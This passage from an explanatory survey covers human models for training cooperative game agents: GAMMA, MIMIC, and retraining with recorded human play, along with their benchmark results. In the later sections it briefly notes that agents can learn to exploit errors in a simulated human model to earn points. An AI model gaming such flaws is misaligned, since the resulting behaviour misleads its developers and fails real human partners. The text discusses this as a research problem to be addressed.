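Training rewards accurate predictions and applies a KL penalty that keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve. Researchers can then create a new partner for one game by drawing a new z from that curve and running the decoder with it. Because z stays the same throughout the game, a partner that starts by walking clockwise can keep doing so, and the model doesn't have to average everyone into a single player.

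The recordings can come from people, simulated agents or both. To combine them, the researchers train networks on simulated agents, then adjust them using a small number of human games and centre the bell curve on the average z of those games.

This version scored highest in the study with 80 people. It beat the best existing method by 60% in Counter Circuit and by 43% in Multi-strategy Counter, a harder layout with both onions and tomatoes.

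BR-BC was the best existing method in the harder layout, ahead of fictitious co-play. This reverses the result of the 2021 study that introduced fictitious co-play. Human data may matter more when a kitchen allows more strategies, although the two studies also used different amounts of data.

A generative model can't make up for everything missing from its training data. When GAMMA learned from human games alone, it improved on BR-BC in only one of the two layouts. It also failed to learn any strategy with tomatoes when it trained on simulated agents that never used them.

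Later results for GAMMA have been less impressive, with less than half as many deliveries as the best method in the 2026 state-blocking study.

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) uses language to represent the differences between players. Its system, MIMIC, first shows eight recorded games at a time to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text and describes what is distinctive about each player's behaviour. A second network learns to generate numerical versions of such descriptions from recent images of the game, and a BC policy chooses actions based on the current situation and the latest description.

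A researcher can also write a description to make the simulated person behave in a particular way. This could help build training partners with rare habits, as long as the policy has learned to follow the description.

Trivedi and colleagues tested MIMIC in Overcooked with a human proxy as its partner. In Cramped Room it averaged 151.8 points, compared with 115.8 for a BC policy with the same design but no descriptions. In Asymmetric Advantages the averages were 227.6 and 215.8. These scores show that MIMIC is a more capable player than the BC policy, but a human model also has to resemble people, which the scores don't measure.

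It is also unclear how much the language contributes. In a robot task where MIMIC outperformed the BC policy, a version with random numbers in place of the descriptions also outperformed the BC policy, though by less. The experiments used MIMIC as a player, not as a partner for training another agent, so they don't show whether it would reduce exploitation.

### Recording people with the agent

All of these methods try to predict how people will respond to an agent they have never met. Carroll and colleagues suggested a more direct solution in 2019: let people play with the current agent, add those games to the recordings, retrain the human model, and then retrain the agent. Each round adds data from the situations where the model needs to be accurate. If an odd hint earns points only because of an error in the model, the next round of games should reveal the error.

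The drawback is that every round of retraining needs new games with people, and the retrained agent may learn to exploit a different error in the human model. The method is most practical where people already use the agent regularly and agree to let researchers record their games.

Laidlaw and colleagues' *Minecraft* recordings offer a small test of whether such data helps. In half the sessions, an experienced player acted as the builder's assistant. A BC policy trained only on these sessions predicted assisted builders slightly better than one trained on people working alone (a loss of 2.06 versus 2.15). A policy trained on both kinds of session did best, at 1.99. With only nine sessions of each kind, the amount of data seems to have mattered more than how closely it matched the assisted setting. Because the assistant was a person, the recordings don't show how people react to an AI's mistakes.

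New recordings can also show how people change as they get used to an agent, but the human model needs memory to reproduce these changes. Laidlaw and colleagues found that BC policies with memory predicted builders better than those without it. HSP and the Boltzmann policy distribution instead give each simulated person a policy that stays fixed for the whole game. Training with these partners can teach an agent to adapt to people, but it doesn't expose the agent to people who are adapting to it.
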